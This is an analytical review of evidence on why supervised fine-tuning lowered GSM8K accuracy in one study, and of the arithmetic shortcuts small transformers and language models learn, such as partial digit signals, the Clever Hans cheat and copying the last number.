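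Meta tested its models with eight worked examples in the prompt, and a different prompt can change the score considerably. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user tanliboy asked why the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored only about 77% in a standard testing program when Meta had reported 84.5%. Using eight worked examples instead of five raised the score by about a point. Another participant laid out the examples as turns in a conversation, the format that instruct models are trained on, and got 82.3%. The score was 85.4% with wording closer to Meta's. Of two rules for finding the final answer in the model's text, the stricter one gave scores up to nearly 3 points lower.

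The same model, with no further training, can score from 75% to 85%. Scores after DPO and KTO are close enough to that range that these methods may have barely changed the models' arithmetic. The difference after SFT is too large for ordinary variation in prompts to explain. Format could still explain part of it, for instance if SFT taught the models to write their final answers in a way that the scoring program missed.

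If DPO changed the models very little, its steady scores don't show that it resisted the cue, because a model that learns almost nothing from its training data also learns almost nothing from the artifacts in it. DPO can leave accuracy almost unchanged when the training pairs contain no useful information. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) used DPO to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on GSM8K response pairs that had been scored at random, and accuracy went from 67.83% to 67.74%. When a strong judge model scored the responses instead, DPO raised accuracy by 7.7 points.

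### Does SFT lower scores without any contamination?

It can. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics solutions that a stronger model had written, with no planted cue. The model solved 94.0% of the GSM8K test problems before training, 87.6% after SFT, 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after GRPO.

Some of the SFT solutions were wrong, but these errors don't seem to explain the loss. The same researchers trained another version only on solutions that a program had verified as correct, and it scored about the same as plain SFT. The result also held for Llama-3.2-3B, which is the same size and family as the smallest model Shuieh and colleagues used. On that model, DPO scored 5 to 7 points higher than SFT and similar methods.

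This is the closest available substitute for the missing clean-data comparison, and it shows the same pattern, with SFT ending below the starting point and DPO staying near it. But the gap is 6 points rather than 22, so it can't explain all of the results of Shuieh and colleagues. It also shares one of their weaknesses. Nikolich and colleagues trained DPO at a tenth of the learning rate used for the other methods, and on about 1,800 pairs of solutions, compared with 75,000 single solutions for SFT. They therefore treat the difference in accuracy as suggestive and say that a comparison at the same learning rate is still needed.

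The damage may come from the style of the solutions, because SFT on GSM8K makes an instruct model imitate the dataset's writers instead of setting out calculations in its own way. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the reference answers in its training data a lower probability than its own answers. Training on the reference answers led to overfitting and the loss of skills the model already had. Training on the model's own response, or on a paraphrase of the reference, wherever either was valid, preserved more of its other abilities. These substitutions don't make the arithmetic more correct, so any benefit would come from reducing the mismatch between the model's style and the dataset's, which exists whether or not the data contains a planted word.

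DPO is less exposed to this, because the features that both responses share largely cancel out.

### SFT also had far more training

Shuieh and colleagues gave the three methods different amounts of training. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × rate, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
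| SFT | 3 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.000003 | 1 |
| KTO | 1 | 0.000005 | 1.7 |

The last column is only a rough guide to how far training could move each model, because the methods have different loss functions and the same learning rate doesn't have the same effect in each. Practitioners normally use lower rates for DPO, and when Nikolich and colleagues tried a higher one, training became unstable. Still, a factor of 20 is a large difference to ignore when explaining why one method changed the models more than another.

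Training probably took few weight updates in every case. The size of the training set isn't known, but if it had 7,473 problems, like GSM8K's, and the batch size was 512, an epoch would have taken about 15 updates. SFT would then have taken about 45 updates over three epochs, and DPO about 15 over one.

Several experiments show that the learning rate can determine how much SFT damages a model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares SFT at 0.00002, the rate that Shuieh and colleagues used, with SFT at a quarter of that rate. Scores on the mathematics competition AIME were nearly the same (22.08 and 21.25 on the 2024 problems). On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model's score fell from 73.94 before training to 54.42 at the higher rate, but only to 68.87 at the lower one.

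Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) studied this more systematically in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and found two SFT settings that worked about equally well on the new task. The model trained with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. They argue that much of the forgetting other researchers have blamed on SFT itself came from those researchers' choice of settings. The method they compared with SFT, which trains on the model's own output, was less sensitive to settings but also caused serious forgetting at some of them.

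*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares models trained at different learning rates until they reach the same loss on the training data. The models trained at higher rates still did worse on six tests of general ability, which suggests that learning the new data more thoroughly doesn't fully explain why higher rates do more damage.

Most of these experiments measure changes in abilities outside the training task. GSM8K is an exception because the models were trained on a task they could already do. One would expect this practice to protect that ability, so a loss of 30 points is surprising even at a high learning rate. This is a reason to doubt that the training settings explain the whole gap.

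A lower learning rate isn't always better, either. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one epoch of SFT on Qwen3-14B-Base at a rate of 0.00005 raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 61.8% to 69.3%. One epoch at a fifth of that rate lowered it to 58.6%. The IFEval score fell at both rates, and more at the lower one. After a second epoch at the lower rate, the MMLU-Pro score recovered to 69.4%. Unlike the models Shuieh and colleagues used, this one had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A fair comparison requires trying each method at several learning rates and lengths of training, rather than giving them all the same low rate.

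### The best case for the artifact explanation

The argument for Shuieh and colleagues' conclusion is that even 10% contamination may be enough to teach the model the shortcut in full. In a training set the size of GSM8K's, 10% would be almost 750 examples, and SFT went through them three times. If that was enough, raising contamination to 90% would add nothing, and the flat scores would come after a large drop between 0% and 10%.

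The size and consistency of the gap are also some evidence that contamination hurts SFT. SFT scored lower than DPO and KTO with both patterns and at both levels. DPO and KTO could also have learned from the preference data to treat the planted word as a sign of quality, but their accuracy didn't fall when the word became more common. SFT raises the probability of every token in the accepted solution, relevant or not, which may plausibly explain why it would learn irrelevant features when the other two methods didn't.

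The two patterns should do very different amounts of harm, but at 10% contamination SFT scored 55.1% with one and 53.8% with the other, a difference well within chance. The two runs shared the other 90% of their examples, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the style of the solutions. The simplest explanation is that these shared factors determined the score, and that SFT on clean GSM8K data would also have scored about 55%.

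The saturation argument also doesn't explain why SFT's accuracy rose by 10 points in the restricted range. If 10% contamination had already taught the shortcut in full, a further 80% should not have improved accuracy, unless small answers were common in the test.

On the evidence so far, the SFT procedure is more likely than the planted cues to have lowered the scores. This evidence comes from one experiment with three models, and one more training run on clean data could overturn the conclusion.

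### An experiment that would decide it

The most useful addition is that clean run. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) included one in a related experiment, which altered the wording of different shares of the training instructions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81.1% on GSM8K when a quarter of its training instructions were altered and 80.6% when half were. It also scored 80.6% after training on unaltered instructions, and the vanilla model scored 79.9%. Only the comparison with these last two scores makes it clear that the alterations did no harm.

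For the planted cues, the competing explanations lead to different predictions:

| Measurement | If the cues lower SFT's accuracy | If the training procedure lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 0% contaminated data | close to the untrained model, well above 55% | about 55% |
| SFT at a lower learning rate, same contamination | still low, once the model has learned the cue | much closer to the untrained model |
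| Wrong answers between 1 and 5 | more common as contamination rises | about equally common at every level |
| Accuracy on problems with answers above 5 | falls as contamination rises | changes little |

The last two rows require reporting accuracy separately for test answers between 1 and 5. An average over all answers can hide a shortcut, because gains on small answers may cancel losses on large ones. Wrong answers can reveal a cue that overall accuracy hides, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with answer C.

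The equivalent check for the planted words is to count how often "the", "number" and "in" appeared in the accepted solutions before anyone planted them, and how often the models wrote them after training. If "in" went from 95% of the solutions to 97%, there was no real contamination to study. If the trained models wrote "number" in nine out of ten solutions and still got the arithmetic right, they had learned the artifact without being harmed by it. An arbitrary word that GSM8K solutions never use would make a much cleaner cue than "the".

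The division trick needs its own control. One training set could include the extra division with answers restricted to 1–5, and another an extra division by 2 or 3 with answers spread over the usual range. Any difference in results would be due to the range of answers rather than the added step. The test should also include questions that contain "divide it by 20.0" but have a larger answer, such as 40. A model that uses the phrase as a signal for a small answer would fail on these questions while doing well on the rest.

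Matching the amount of training is harder, because SFT and DPO have no common unit for it. Joshi and colleagues recommend trying each method at a range of settings and choosing among them by the same rule, which counts both gains on the new task and how well the model keeps its earlier abilities. Here the rule could use clean problems that are in neither the training set nor the final test. Running DPO on randomly labeled pairs would also help. If accuracy were the same as with the contaminated pairs, the steady scores in the original experiment would suggest weak training rather than robustness.

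The final test should use all 1,319 problems. With three models, that would reduce the standard error of a change in mean accuracy from about 1.8 points to 1.1. Comparing the models problem by problem, as Nikolich and colleagues did, makes better use of the same data because it counts only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't. Several training runs at each setting would show how much the scores vary with the random seed alone.

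## Why does token-by-token training reward partial signals in arithmetic?

Long multiplication of 47 by 36 starts at the right, where 7 × 6 = 42 gives the digit 2 and a carry of 4. In the next column, 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, and adding the carry makes 49, which gives the digit 9 and another carry of 4. Then 4 × 3 plus the carry makes 16, so the answer is 1692.

A model can predict two of the four digits in 47 × 36 = 1692 without doing the full multiplication. The final 2 needs only 7 × 6. The 1 follows from rough size, since a number in the forties times a number in the thirties lies between 1200 and 1911. The 6 and the 9 have no such shortcut. The 9, for example, depends on all four digits in the question.

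If each digit is a token, the SFT loss on the answer to 47 × 36 is the sum of four terms, one per digit, and a model can lower two of them without doing the multiplication. This can happen even when nobody has planted a cue in the training data. The rule for the last digit is correct for that part of the answer, not a spurious correlation, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors.

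### How much a partial signal is worth

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured such signals with a quantity they call relative information gain. For an output digit Y and some part X of the question, it is

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. A value of 0 means that X doesn't help at all, and 1 means that X settles Y completely.

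When two numbers are multiplied, 27 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits give a product ending in 0, and 9 give one ending in 5. The endings 2, 4, 6 and 8 come from 12 pairs each, and 1, 3, 7 and 9 from 4 pairs each. The entropy of this distribution is 3.034 bits.

Now suppose that one of the two final digits is known:

- 1, 3, 7 or 9 leaves all ten endings equally likely (3.322 bits)
- 2, 4, 6 or 8 leaves the five even endings equally likely (2.322 bits)
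- 5 leaves 0 and 5 equally likely (1 bit)
- 0 leaves only 0 (0 bits)

The average is (4 × 3.322 + 4 × 2.322 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 2.358 bits, so the relative information gain is (3.034 − 2.358) / 3.034 = 0.223. Knowing both final digits removes all uncertainty, so the gain is 1.000.

Dziri and colleagues give these values for the product of two two-digit numbers, written with four digits and a leading zero where necessary:

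| Digit of the product | Known digits of the factors | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | one last digit | 0.223 |
| Last | both last digits | 1.000 |
| First | one first digit | 0.198 |
| First | both first digits | 0.788 |
| Second | both first digits | 0.099 |
| Third | both last digits | 0.110 |

The values hardly change for factors of up to five digits. The value for the first digit is below 1 because the rough size of the factors doesn't always determine that digit. For example, the product of two numbers in the thirties can range from 0900 to 1521.

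Entropy is also the lowest average loss a model can reach with the information it uses, apart from the change from bits to natural logarithms. A model that predicts the last digit only from how often each digit occurs has an average loss of 2.10 on that token. Learning a table of single-digit products removes all of it, while the same two digits remove only 11% of the uncertainty about the third digit. (These figures leave out the earlier digits of the answer, which the model also receives in training.)

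Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would pick up these patterns, and found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole answer. The same was true of GPT-3 after fine-tuning on written-out steps. These models date from 2023 or earlier and are far behind current ones. The match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because someone doing long multiplication carelessly would also make most of their mistakes in the middle digits, which take the most work.

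### Small models learn the highest digit first

Experiments that follow a model through training can separate these possibilities better because they show when it learns each digit. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to add four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The main model had about 10 million parameters and used one token per digit.

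The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. A person would start with the units, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. Zhao and colleagues reversed the written answer, so that 1740 became 0471 and the model had to produce the units digit first. It still learned the thousands digit first, and took longer overall. The order was also the same with two other arrangements of the answer's digits, different random seeds, and models of 20 and 100 million parameters.

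Their explanation uses mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), which is the top line of the formula for relative information gain. Call the digits of one addend a₁a₂a₃ and those of the sum e₀e₁e₂e₃, from highest to lowest. Let cᵢ₋₁ be the carry out of column i. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the addends are uniformly random, then

- I(a₁; e₀) > 0
- I(aᵢ; eⱼ) = 0 for every j > 0
- I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) > 0 for i = 1, 2, 3

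A single digit of an addend gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum and none about any other digit. It becomes informative about the sum's digit in the same column once the carry out of that column is known.

The first statement holds because a 9 in the hundreds place makes a total above 1000 more likely than a 0 does. The second holds in the units column because, if the other three addends end in random digits, the sum is equally likely to end in any digit whether the first addend ends in 7 or 2. The third follows from the case where the units column carries nothing. An addend ending in 9 then forces the other three to end in 0 and the sum to end in 9, while an addend ending in 0 leaves many possibilities open.

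The thousands digit of the sum is the carry out of the hundreds column, so once a model has learned to predict it, the hundreds digit is easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning continues down the columns in this way. They tracked how strongly the model's predictions depended on the input digits, and each sharp fall in the loss came as this dependence reached the level in the training data for one more digit.

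The zeros in the theorem apply to one input digit at a time. All four units digits together determine the units digit of the sum, so their relative information gain is 1, but the models learned that digit last. A model seems to need some reward for getting part of a rule right, even when the rule is simple, and a single units digit provides none in addition problems.

In multiplication, by contrast, one final digit does help, with a gain of 0.223. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models learned the units digit and the highest digits early, then worked inwards from both ends.

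Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about whether reversing the answer helps. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, they trained a model of the same design and size to add two numbers. It reached 100% accuracy only when the answers were reversed, and it needed fewer examples that way. They argue that the highest digit is hard to produce first because it depends on every digit of both numbers. Their task had two numbers rather than four, and they balanced the training data by number of digits and number of carries, so either difference might explain the disagreement about speed. They measured how many examples a model needs to master addition, not the order in which it learns the digits. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to add two numbers and found the same highest-first order of learning.

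### Taking away the top digit

If learning the thousands digit makes the others learnable, preventing a model from learning it should also keep the model from learning the rest. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. With the answers reversed, the model learned none of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Its error rates stayed near the 90% expected from guessing.

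Random digits add noise to training, which might have been the obstacle. A second version of the experiment kept all the answers correct and set the loss on the thousands digit to zero. The error rates for the other three digits again stayed near 90%, this time over 800,000 steps.

The thousands digit comes last in a reversed answer, so the model never has it as input when it predicts the units, tens or hundreds. Removing the loss on that digit therefore took no information away from those predictions, and can only have changed what the model learned to compute internally.

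Higher digits clearly help a model learn lower ones, but it can sometimes learn a digit without the one immediately above it. With reversed answers, randomising the hundreds digit kept the model from learning the units, and it got more than 20% of tens digits wrong. When the tens digit was randomised instead, the model still learned the units. With answers in the normal order and a random hundreds digit, it learned both lower digits but took about five times as long. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between training runs.

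### Half-learned rules can interfere

Sorting shows what can go wrong when a model learns several partial rules at once. The correct procedure is to compare the numbers' lengths, then their first digits, moving to the next digit only if there is a tie. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort four numbers of three or four digits each. The model learned early how long each output number should be, then learned the digit positions roughly in parallel.

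Early in training, the model often combined the rules in the wrong way. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it tended to start its answer with 2, as if a small first digit outweighed the number's length. On problems designed to provoke this mistake, its rate rose to almost 80% and then fell as training continued.

Another type of mistake persisted, in which the model sometimes combined parts of two numbers from the question into a number that was not there. Zhao and colleagues call these mixing errors. For example, given 6589 and 6682 among the inputs, the model might swap their final digits and write 6582 and 6689.

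In the pair 6589 and 6682, the first number has the smaller hundreds digit but the larger units digit. With such conflicting digits, the rate of mixing errors was 6.63%, compared with 3.61% for 6582 and 6689, where the first number is smaller in both digits. The model's overall error rate on ordinary test problems was only 1.7%. When the researchers changed 6682 to 6672, so that the tens digits no longer matched, the mixing errors disappeared. The model therefore had some way of keeping the numbers apart, but it failed when they were too similar.

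The choice of training data also mattered. A model trained on numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999 soon sorted new numbers from the same distribution perfectly. But uniformly drawn numbers rarely share their first three digits, and most have four digits. When only the fourth digit differed, the model put the digits in the right order about 70% of the time. On lists containing one number of each length from one to four digits, it was right less than 10% of the time. The model had learned a shortcut that an ordinary in-distribution test would have missed.

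### The Clever Hans cheat

Partial signals can come from the answer as well as the question, because teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the misuse of these tokens the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

They demonstrated this with a path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead from a starting point, and one ends at the goal. The question lists all the connections in random order and names the start and the goal. Suppose there are two paths, one running 5, 12, 40, 7 and the other 5, 31, 8, 26, and the goal is 26. The correct answer is 5, 31, 8, 26.

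In training, a model that has to predict 8 already has 31, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts at 31. It can find 26 in the same way. It can't find 31 this way because two connections lead away from 5, and choosing between them requires working backwards from the goal, from 26 to 8 and from 8 to 31. Every later token follows from 31.

The model could have learned how the path fits together from the later tokens, but once it can predict them by looking up one connection at a time, their loss is almost zero. Only the decisive token still has a substantial loss. An error on that token gives little indication of which step in the backward search went wrong, so the model would have to learn the whole procedure at once.

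Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples and tested them on new ones of the same form. Accuracy was about 50% with two paths, 20% with five and 10% with ten, the same as picking a path at random. When given the first step of a randomly chosen path, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. This is direct evidence that the models had learned the look-up rule.

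The models could solve the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the path started at the goal and each step needed only one look-up, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in almost every case. They also trained a model on the decisive token alone, without the rest of the path, and it still did no better than chance. So the later tokens stop helping the model with the first choice, but they don't seem to mislead it.

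Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, found the same chance-level accuracy after fine-tuning pretrained models. When they inserted a later part of the path before the decisive token in some training examples, accuracy rose to 100% on the shorter path length they tested, even when the model wrote its answer in the ordinary way. The failure therefore depends heavily on how the training text is arranged, and Frydenlund's success with teacher forcing on this task also shows that it isn't inevitable.

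### Does the cheat affect written arithmetic?

There is little evidence from arithmetic. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small model to add two three-digit numbers, once in the usual way and once with blank tokens in place of the earlier answer digits. With the blanks, the model needed fewer examples to learn the task, which suggests that the correct digits hindered learning. Reversing the order of the answer's digits worked even better.

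They suggest that the leading digits of a sum may hint at the later ones. For instance, if two random digits add up to 10 or more, the units digit of the sum is more likely to be small. But knowing whether the tens digit is 0 or 1 removes only about 9% of the uncertainty about the units digit, so a shortcut in addition, if one exists, can't replace the calculation. In the path-finding task, by contrast, one earlier token completely determines the next.

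Worked solutions to word problems are less exposed to this problem because they put the intermediate steps before the answer. By the time a model has to predict the 72 in Natalia's problem, the earlier steps have reduced the task to one addition. A chain of thought is meant to let the model use earlier tokens in this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that difficult multi-step tasks can become learnable when the steps come before the hard token. Models fail at their task because the hard token comes first and the steps leading to it are never written down.

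This suggests that the cheat might matter in arithmetic when a solution puts the hard token at the start, either by stating 72 before explaining it or by opening with a step that makes sense only in view of a later one. In Natalia's problem, the decisive choices are to divide by 2 and then to add, and the words "half as many" and "altogether" in the question support both. A model can make these choices without looking ahead, although it might do so by relying on those words alone.

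Zhao and colleagues have some evidence from word problems, though it doesn't address teacher forcing. They took 50 GSM8K problems that involve adding several quantities and gave each up to six extra clauses. All ten open models they tested became less accurate as the sums grew longer. In some solutions, a model wrote down every quantity correctly but then left one out of the total or counted it twice. They compare these errors to the mixing errors in sorting but don't claim to have shown a common mechanism. The errors could also be ordinary mistakes in copying a long list.

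### The effect of number tokens

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects which partial signals it can use. With one token per digit, the last token of 47 × 36 = 1692 can be predicted from 7 × 6, and the first from the answer's rough size. Llama 3 splits the same answer into 169 and 2. The last token is just as easy to predict, but rough size only narrows the first to a number from 120 to 191. A model that spread its probability evenly over these 72 numbers would have a loss of 4.28 on that token, compared with 6.80 for an even spread over all three-digit numbers. Training therefore still rewards the rough estimate, even though it will rarely produce the right token. In 47 × 16 = 752, the whole answer is one token, so the last digit has no loss of its own.

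In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of encoding numbers in small models trained from scratch. Single-digit tokens gave consistently better results than tokens of up to three digits. This would be expected if separate digits provide more partial signals to learn from, but a model with three-digit tokens also has to learn roughly a thousand number tokens instead of ten, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

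Their own scheme represents each number as a single token made up of 64 binary digits. It did best on comparisons and single-step calculations, where it was almost perfect. It also changes which wrong answers training treats as nearly right. In binary, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 3 is 0011. If the correct answer is 7, an output of 8 gets all four of these digits wrong and an output of 3 gets only one wrong, so training penalises 8 more even though 8 is closer to 7.

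*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks difficult only because of how the digits are arranged. A model with 321 parameters, which updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours, learned the rules of long multiplication and remained 100% accurate on numbers 683 times as long as those in training. Transformers failed with the same arrangement, so a good arrangement isn't enough on its own.

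### Is this only a stage?

People also learn the easy parts of a skill before the hard ones. If a model later learns the whole procedure, its early reliance on partial signals does no lasting harm and may even be necessary.

The addition experiments support this view. Zhao and colleagues' main models eventually learned all four digits, and their wrong answers moved closer to the correct sum as they learned. Models that scored above 97% on ordinary problems also did well on unusual ones, with 95% accuracy on sums of four numbers that had the largest possible carry in every column. In the tests without the thousands digit, the lower digits became harder to learn, so for addition the easy signal is a step towards the full rule.

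In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. It quickly learned the two lowest digits of the product and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 made no difference, and neither did using a larger model with 12 layers instead of 2.

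The small model had enough capacity for the task. When Bai and colleagues added a second loss that trained it to predict the running total for each column, like the 42, 49 and 16 in 47 × 36, its accuracy rose to 99%. A model trained with written steps, a few more of which were removed in each epoch, reached 100%. Ordinary training did not reward computing the running totals. Scale may still help, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication.

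Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but did badly on larger ones, and continuing training for the equivalent of 60 epochs didn't improve its results on the larger problems. The model therefore hadn't learned a procedure that works regardless of the numbers' length, but partial signals hadn't stopped it from getting whole answers right on the familiar sizes.

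One plausible way to reconcile these results is that learning an easy signal helps the model learn the full task only when it makes the remaining tokens easier to predict. Predicting the top digit of a sum gives the model a carry that it can use in the next column. In the path-finding task, looking up the next connection doesn't help with the first choice. The middle digits of a long product seem closer to the path-finding case, because neither end of the answer reveals the running totals. Training on written intermediate results should then make the model less likely to get stuck on the easy signal, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results. Their addition model needed about 60,000 training steps with answers alone, but only 1,000 when the training text included the total of each column.

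### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from models that started with no knowledge of numbers or language. Zhao and colleagues used such models in their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used them in most of theirs, and the tokenization tests used them too. Bai and colleagues' model also started this way, although they call its training "standard fine-tuning".

A few of the results involve pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on sums of four numbers, none of which it could solve beforehand. It too learned the highest digit first, but it had not reached full accuracy when training ended after 200,000 steps. GPT-2 Large, also pretrained, was one of the models that failed at path-finding. Pretraining therefore doesn't remove these effects when the task is new to the model.

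Pretraining can change which training format works best. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained models could learn some arithmetic from relatively few examples, but that reversed answers, which help models trained from scratch, could lower the pretrained models' accuracy. Their pretraining data already contained sums written in the normal order.

The Llama models in Shuieh et al. differ even more from the small transformers, because they could already solve most GSM8K problems before SFT. A model that already gives 72 a high probability after "48 + 24 =" has little to gain from a rule that supplies only the 7 or only the 2. Partial signals can explain why a model learning a new calculation may reduce its loss without mastering it, but not why a model that can already calculate would get worse. They therefore explain little of the low SFT scores in that study.

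## Which shortcuts have been found in models that do arithmetic?

Researchers can test whether a trained model uses a suspected rule by changing a number in the problem, a line of the written solution or some of the model's internal values, then checking whether the answer changes as the rule predicts.

### Chaining the numbers together

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions with up to five steps. For example, given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, the model had to find c immediately, without writing down a or b. All calculations were modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so every number fit in a single token.

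When the training problems listed their steps in the order they are calculated, the model solved 100% of test problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Lin and colleagues had removed test problems whose earlier steps matched a training problem, so the model couldn't have recalled the intermediate results.

They used activation patching to see how the model did this. They ran the model on one problem, replaced some of its internal values with values from a similar problem, and measured how far the score of the right answer fell. If the two problems had different numbers but the same intermediate result, replacing the values that followed that result made little difference. If the intermediate result differed, the score fell much further. The model had apparently worked out each result (8, then 5, then 9) and used it in the next step, much as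 a person would.

A model trained on shuffled steps did much worse. The table gives its accuracy on shuffled test problems, first overall and then by the number of steps that subtract a variable, as in b = 3 − a.

| Steps | All problems (%) | None (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| 4 | 53 | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 5 | 37 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

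If no step subtracts a variable, a model can ignore a and b and add up the numbers with their signs. The example becomes 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. If the second step is instead b = 3 − a, then a is still 8, but b is −5 and c is −1, which is 22 modulo 23. The shortcut now gives the wrong answer unless the model reverses the signs of 6 and 2, and another subtracted variable could reverse them again.

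A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so about 42% of four-step problems have no subtracted variables. These easy problems account for roughly four-fifths of the model's 53% score. On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, the model did no better than guessing, which would be right about 4% of the time.

The model trained on ordered steps lost only a little accuracy on problems that subtracted a variable, even when they had seven steps, so the difficulty of such problems doesn't seem to explain why the model trained on shuffled steps failed. That model solved only 20% of five-step problems with one subtracted variable, even when the test problems were in order. This is good evidence that the training data determined which method each model learned. The model trained on ordered steps also depended on a regularity. Each step in its training data used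 the result of the step just before it, so the model never had to work out which earlier result a letter stood for.

Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models from 2024 when the models had to answer without writing out steps. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables, but only about 30% of those with two. It did better than that on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables.

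Newer models can do more without writing out their steps, at least on questions that combine facts. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows whether the newer models still chain numbers.

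A study of Llama 3 8B suggests how a pretrained model can add three numbers without storing a subtotal. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) kept the tokens from exchanging information in roughly the first half of the model's layers. They then let only the last token receive information from the others, and only in two layers. The altered model still correctly answered 99.5% of the A + B + C sums that the original had got right. It can't have worked out A + B at an earlier token and passed the result on, so it must have combined the numbers at the last token.

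This fits with chaining, but chaining doesn't explain all of the model's mistakes. Adding up signed numbers would also solve A − B + C, yet the original Llama 3 8B got only 29.6% of those problems right, compared with 99.4% for A + B + C. Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the same size, got 97.7%.

### Copying the last number

Written steps should make chaining unnecessary, because the model can use each intermediate result. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested whether three small models use these steps when they give their final answer. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

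GSM8K solutions end with the marker #### followed by the answer. Liu took problems that the model had already solved and corrupted different parts of a worked solution. Liu then placed the solution and the marker at the start of the model's reply, so that the model wrote only the answer. For a problem whose solution ends with 48 + 24 = 72, one version would keep the earlier steps correct but end with 48 + 24 = 96. A model that used the steps could still answer 72, while a model that copied the last number would answer 96.

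| Solution given to the model | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong steps, right final number | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No solution | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

(The rows use slightly different subsets of the problems. Gemma's scores are low even with a correct solution because it coped badly with having its reply started for it.)

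Corrupting the steps made almost no difference as long as the final number was right. When the final number was wrong, correct steps were barely more useful than wrong ones. But when Liu cut the solution off before the answer, Qwen's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 39.9%. The model could therefore complete some of the calculations, most of which needed only one more operation, but it didn't do this when there was a number to copy.

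In another test, Liu left the correct answer in place and added a new wrong number after it. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma did so only 12% to 19% of the time on the problems where it could be tested reliably. The wording around the number also affected the results. Qwen copied the number 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed "Note:". So the shortcut is closer to repeating the last number presented as the answer than to repeating whatever number comes last.

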